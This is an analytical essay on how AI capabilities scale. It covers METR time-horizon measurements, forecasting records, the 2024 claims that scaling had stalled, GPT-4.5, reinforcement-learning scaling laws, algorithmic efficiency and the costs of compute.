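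The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimate of any individual horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Plausible systematic errors could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same amount moves the line up or down on a logarithmic graph without changing its slope. The slope would change if the errors grew with task length, for example if METR had hired more capable people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

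### When the tasks become too easy

If a model succeeds at nearly every task, the tests can show that its horizon is long but not how long. By early 2026 the best models were approaching this point. The Decoder reports that in March METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR later warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

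Human completion times were also less reliable for the few long tasks. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for errors in task lengths might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, although it couldn't rule out no change or a 60% reduction. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 40%, apparently because the model was very good at some of them.

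This makes it hard to recognise a change in the trend. When Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to show progress speeding up, the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks, but that can also change the trend, as it did in January 2026.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is partly about this difficulty. It added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.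 A week-long horizon on tasks that a program can check is therefore poor evidence of how well a model would do on week-long tasks that require judgement.

### Why dates don't isolate the effect of scale

Like OpenAI's losses by date, time horizons reflect the combined effects of compute, better methods and data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. If these grow together, even a long series of accurate measurements can't separate their effects.

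Suppose the horizon grows sevenfold each year while training compute grows fourfold. These two explanations fit the record equally well:

| | Compute matters more | Compute matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of four times the compute | Horizon × 4 | Horizon × 2 |
| Effect of a year's other improvements | Horizon × 1.75 | Horizon × 3.5 |
| Growth in a normal year | × 7 | × 7 |
| Growth if compute stops increasing | × 1.75 | × 3.5 |
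| Growth if compute increases 16-fold | × 28 | × 14 |

The explanations lead to different forecasts only when compute grows at an unusual rate, which is when a developer or government would most want a forecast. A trend over time is useful for guessing what next year's models will do if the industry carries on as before. A series of models of different sizes, all trained with the same recipe, is much better evidence for estimating what one company would gain from a larger training run.

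### How well people have forecast

Forecasters can take into account things that a curve leaves out, such as a promising new method. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on future benchmark scores. Professional forecasters predicted the best results that anyone would report by the end of June in each of the next four years. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The two language benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, the full set of competition problems from which MATH Level 5 comes:

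| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% |

Both predictions were publicly recorded in advance, and both were too low. The forecasters had expected a score of about 52% on MATH in 2025, so progress was roughly three years ahead of their forecast.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva scored 33.6% when it gave one answer per problem and 50.3% when Google's researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. This voting accounted for about 17 of the 38 points by which the forecast missed. A forecaster with a perfect scaling law for pretraining would still have had to anticipate the specialised data and the voting. The MMLU result came from Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher without using more compute.

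More than four years later, experts were still underestimating progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Within weeks METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecasts much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week is close to the top of Cotra's range, although METR measured it with new tasks.

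Cotra's adjustment was in the right direction but too small. Neither case shows that people forecast worse than curves do, since a curve through the scores available in 2021 would also have failed to predict Minerva's score, and the long-run trend in horizons did worse than Cotra. Forecasters have one advantage over a fitted line because they can give an honest range wide enough to include a change in methods.

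### Average scores and consistent performance

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score may say little about whether people can rely on the model. Consider two invented models that each get 90% on a test:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How it fails | Always fails the same 10% of questions | Has a 10% chance of failing any question |
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions it gets right five times out of five | 90% | 59% |

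If a model always fails on the same questions, users can learn to avoid them, but they can't do this if it might fail on any question. Real models fail in both ways. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

An agent with a long 50% time horizon isn't necessarily reliable either, because 50% is too low a success rate for most work. In the earlier example, the agent with a five-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of 75 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three minutes. METR publishes the 80% figure but not the 99% one. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result completely.

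## The 2024 claim that scaling had stopped

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that leading AI developers were gaining less than they had hoped from building larger models. Most of the reporters' sources were unnamed employees. Platformer's newsletter article *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects the reports. It quotes The Information on Orion, a large model that OpenAI was then training. Orion did better than OpenAI's earlier models, but the improvement was much smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one employee said it might be no better at coding. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's schedule for a new model had slipped.

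Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off, as Hu and Tong reported in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). At a conference that December, he said that "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He reasoned that computing power keeps growing but the supply of text does not, because "we have but one internet". He also compared training data to fossil fuels, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says AI is reaching "peak data"*.

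OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on social media, "There is no wall." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, conceded that only past experience supported the trend, but thought it would probably continue. Neither gave any figures. Both men ran companies that depended on investors' faith in scaling, while Sutskever had just founded a company that was looking for an alternative.

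### Four claims about a wall

The phrase "hitting a wall" covered at least four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The scaling law for loss has broken | A large model's loss is clearly above the value predicted from smaller models |
| Improvements have become harder to notice | Loss is on trend, but users see little difference |
| Good training data are running out | Developers can't find enough new text for a larger run |
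| Larger models cost too much | The improvement arrives as predicted but isn't worth the price |

The press reports contained no predicted or measured losses, so they couldn't support the first claim. They compared Orion with its developers' hopes and with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A model can fall short of both and still have exactly the loss the curve predicts, because a power law implies that each further improvement takes more compute than the last.

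A shortage of data can also end progress even if the scaling law still holds. The next table applies the refitted Chinchilla formula, starting from Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. In one column, developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion. In the other, they have no more text and can only add parameters.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss, data growing | Reducible loss, data fixed |
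|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.078 |

With the data fixed, the reducible loss cannot fall below 0.075, however large the model. The calculation leaves out any gains developers might get from reusing text or generating more of it. Still, it shows that Sutskever's December argument is compatible with a perfectly accurate scaling law. His earlier remark about a plateau is harder to assess because he didn't say what he had measured.

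### GPT-4.5 as a test

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model and answered without a long stage of written reasoning, so it was a fairly direct test of larger-scale pretraining. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked whether returns were tailing off. Chen replied that "we are seeing the same returns" and that the model had performed as projected from OpenAI's earlier models.

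OpenAI published neither the projections nor the result they referred to, so outsiders had even less to check than with GPT-4. *GPT-4.5*, a commentator's notes on a later talk by the model's developers, quotes one of them as saying that test loss remained predictable. Another said that some work was now "much more data bound", whereas GPT-4 had been limited mainly by compute. The commentator nevertheless took the model as evidence that scaling laws had failed, because the lower loss did not make it interesting enough to justify its price. That is a judgement about the model's value, and the loss could still have been exactly as predicted.

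OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its everyday predecessor, and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
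| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table, and its factual knowledge improved a great deal. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that the two improvements OpenAI emphasised, fewer invented facts and better emotional intelligence, are hard to notice in casual use. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's in only 57% to 63% of comparisons.

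According to Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, accuracy on the hardest part of GPQA rises by roughly 12 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. GPT-4.5 scored about 18 points higher than GPT-4o, more than that trend would predict from ten times the compute. But OpenAI disclosed neither model's compute and had also changed its data and methods, so the extra compute may not account for the whole gain.

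*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* tried to isolate the effect of pretraining compute. It fitted benchmark scores to compute for eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which had 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other, so their training methods were probably similar. It then extended the trend to GPT-4.5, assuming that model used ten times GPT-4's compute, and found that GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. The comparison was made after GPT-4.5's scores were known, and it relied on leaked figures for GPT-4. One reader pointed out that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, which could have hidden a smaller contribution from pretraining.

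GPT-4.5 is therefore good evidence against the claim that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing better models. It doesn't show whether the loss law held, because OpenAI published no predicted or measured loss at the time.

GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence for the claim about cost. OpenAI charged developers 15 times as much for input to GPT-4.5 as for input to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for output. The far cheaper o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 at science, mathematics and software repair. Within two months of releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

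Comparing GPT-4.5's debut with GPT-4's was also unfair. GPT-4 had directly followed GPT-3.5, but OpenAI released several improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so users had already received part of the improvement. Epoch AI found large benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### OpenAI's o1 and a different kind of scaling

While reporters were asking about pretraining, OpenAI had started to scale reinforcement learning. It used this method to train its o1 model, released in preview in September 2024, on problems that required several steps. In this training, a model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, receives a reward if the answer is right, and becomes more likely to reason in ways that earn rewards. The trained model also uses more compute on each question, because it writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

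That gave OpenAI two new ways to improve its models, by increasing the compute used for reinforcement learning or the compute used to answer, called inference compute. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1's performance improved consistently with both. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* adds that o1 far outperformed GPT-4o on science and mathematics without using much more training compute.

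Noam Brown, who worked on o1, illustrated the value of inference compute with an earlier result from poker. Giving a program 20 seconds of computation on a hand had improved its play as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a narrow game with clear rules, so this figure can't be applied to language models.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had spent so little on it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling post-training adds only 2% to the total. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new techniques could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million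 of post-training, cutting the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

This is why GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Developers were also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold step would have tied up a large share of them for months, and OpenAI also needed them for experiments and serving customers.

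If post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, as one estimate suggests, it rises from 1% of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Tripling it then doubles total training compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* therefore expected its growth to slow to that of training compute in general, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which is consistent with a return to larger runs, though better data or methods could also explain it.

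### An S-shaped law for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a formula for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, based on experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). They measured the pass rate on mathematics problems and fitted:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

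Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which it has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. M and B together describe efficiency, or how quickly training approaches the ceiling. The formula can be rearranged to show this:

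gain so far / gain still to come = (C/M)^B

Ten times the compute multiplies this ratio by 10 if B is 1 and by 100 if B is 2. Khatri's team combined the best methods it found into a recipe called ScaleRL, which had a B of 2.01. Replacing ScaleRL's way of calculating the training loss with an older one reduced B to 1.77 but barely changed the ceiling.

A recipe with a higher ceiling can look worse in a short test. For example, two invented recipes both start at 20% with a B of 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and an M of 1,000 GPU-hours, and recipe Y has a ceiling of 65% and an M of 4,000 GPU-hours.

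| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| 4,000 | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| 16,000 | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| 100,000 | 49.7% | 63.3% |

Someone who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose X. Khatri and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used larger batches or let the model write longer chains of reasoning. Both changes slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. In one version of their recipe, calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs suggested that such estimates were accurate to about 0.02.

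To test the law, the team fitted it to the early part of a training run, extended the curve and then continued the run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, they used the first 16,000 to predict the results up to 45,000. The measured pass rates closely followed both curves.

The extrapolation factors were only 2 and 2.8, compared with about 1,000 for GPT-4's programming forecast. The team also predicted the rest of a run already under way, on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The law applies to one model and one set of training data, so it can't predict how a larger model would respond. It held across several recipes, but only stable ones, and some of the design choices the team tried became unstable in longer runs.

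A ceiling is also hard to estimate before the curve begins to flatten, and *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most developers can't afford to train for that long. The paper compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which the pass rate rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the known results very well. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but more erratic in coding and planning. The linear law must fail at some point, because with enough compute it predicts a pass rate above 100%.

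### Agents that improve while they work

ByteDance's Seed research team found a similar curve in how agents improve after training. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and mathematical proof. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours, submitting attempts and receiving feedback. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the agent improves only by using its notes, files and earlier results.

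The ByteDance team ran five models for a total of about 38,000 hours. Averaged over all tasks, each model's best score so far followed the curve:

score = S / (1 + (M/t)^B)

This is Khatri's formula with a starting score of zero and time, t, in place of training compute. S is the ceiling and M is the time to reach half of it. The team suggests that solving one part of a task makes other parts easier, so progress speeds up at first, then slows as fewer parts remain. Progress on individual tasks was much more irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps.

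The fits were extremely close, and curves based on the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below one point. These later scores were fairly easy to predict, because the averages rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, and a best-so-far score can never fall. Several other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the data don't show that this formula is the right one.

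A comparison on 17 tasks gives better evidence that the agents were learning. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked continuously for 12 hours, but 36.1 when the team split the time into six fresh attempts and kept the best result, so luck over many attempts can't explain the difference.

The study is best known for finding that learning speed doubles about every three months. The team measured how much each model gained in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models started with similar scores. From GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the gain grew about eightfold. *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026) describes this doubling as something agents can achieve by working in real environments for longer, but the study found that newer models learn faster than older ones. Like METR's time horizons, this is a trend across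 release dates and doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

### Methods that work better at larger scale

Some of the progress since 2024 has come from better methods. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and usually express it as a saving in compute:

efficiency gain = compute the old method would need / compute the new method uses

If a new method reaches a given loss with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3. A single number is enough only if the saving is the same at every scale, and often it isn't. In a hypothetical example from *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary models at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP.

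A developer who tested this method only at 10²⁰ FLOP would see a saving of about 9% and might decide it wasn't worth the extra complexity. If the gain grew steadily between Davidson's two figures, it would be about 1.4 at 10²¹ FLOP and 1.8 at 10²², so small tests at all three scales would reveal the trend. Transformers showed this pattern, as their advantage over LSTMs grew as loss fell. A single small test can also lead developers to overestimate a method's benefit at larger scales, as with the optimizer Muon, whose advantage shrank in larger models.

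Scale-dependent methods also complicate estimates of how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with new methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, the new methods appear to reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. But at the 2025 scale, they might reduce it by a factor of only 2.5. The rest of the apparent gain comes from using the new methods at a larger scale.

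Davidson is interested in what would happen if AI automated AI research while the supply of chips stayed almost constant. The smaller figure applies in that case, because new methods would not get the extra compute that makes them look so good. He thinks the correction is modest if companies measure progress every few months, but he asks them to publish the data needed to check this.

### Exponential resources and falling costs

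The philosopher Toby Ord's essay for Forethought, *The Scaling Paradox*, is less favorable about the o1 results. OpenAI's graphs show accuracy rising in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If accuracy rises by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, going from 30% to 60% takes 1,000 times the compute. Steady gains therefore require exponentially growing resources, which in computer science is usually a sign of a brute-force method.

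Better algorithms reduce the compute needed, but Ord argues that they don't change this relationship. He cites estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year and that better methods have cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, which together make effective compute grow 12-fold a year. At that rate, a developer in the example would gain 10 points about every 11 months. If training compute stopped growing, the same gain would take about 25 months. Ord is right about most improvements to a given design, but the change from LSTMs to transformers made the loss curve steeper as well as lower.

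Meanwhile, the cost of using a model at any fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall that is far larger than the average rate would produce.

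Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely with the benchmark and the method. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that estimated that the price of text at a given performance level falls between 10- and 1,000-fold a year. Another found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

Falling costs are consistent with Ord's argument. The price of a given level of performance drops sharply each year, but a company that wants the next improvement still has to multiply its effective compute. GPT-4.5 was expensive partly because it was at the frontier, so its price is a poor guide to what the same scores would cost today.

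### Where scaling stands in December 2026

Two years after the reports that scaling had stopped, AI systems are solving problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), by Andreas Maier, describes an AI-generated proof of how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. The answer was not the one many researchers had expected.

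These proofs refute the idea that AI progress was about to stop in 2024. They don't show how much of the progress came from larger pretraining runs, because the companies also increased reinforcement learning and inference compute and improved their methods. One would also expect this success if reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as it can with a formal proof.

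Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan stress this limitation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR found the same contrast when models that could do a week's work on checkable tasks failed to design a single useful AI evaluation. A curve fitted to results in mathematics or programming may not describe progress in giving legal advice or choosing research questions.

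Some experts still think scaling is reaching its limits. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, published a report by a 12-person panel in November 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years but thinks new, high-quality data are running short and compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to rely on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

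The panel bases its argument on data and money and expects progress to continue by other means, so the mathematical results don't refute it. But giving systems more time to reason still takes compute, so that shift would partly be a change in what developers scale. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts more weight on compute and calls its use in training and inference fundamental to advancing capabilities.

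### Data, power and money

Epoch AI has warned that developers could use up all publicly available text written by people within six years, according to Chen's report of July 2026. Developers can also license private text, have models write new material, or train on problems with checkable answers, though someone has to create enough good problems. Scaling laws fitted to ordinary text don't predict how well these substitutes will work.

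Chips and electricity limit the size of a training run. You expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 40 times GPT-4's estimated compute, before 2027. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Public opposition may also slow construction. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

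Funding for scaling has not run out so far. In January 2025, Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Ai2, thought traditional data-centre scaling would remain viable for about two more years, according to The Decoder (2025). Those two years are nearly over, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

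Rising investment doesn't prove that AI will be profitable. The AI100 panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", and finds no sign of its economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $640 billion a year by late 2028 and $2.6 trillion by late 2029. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast to support this, so spending growth will probably slow within a few years even if every scaling law holds.
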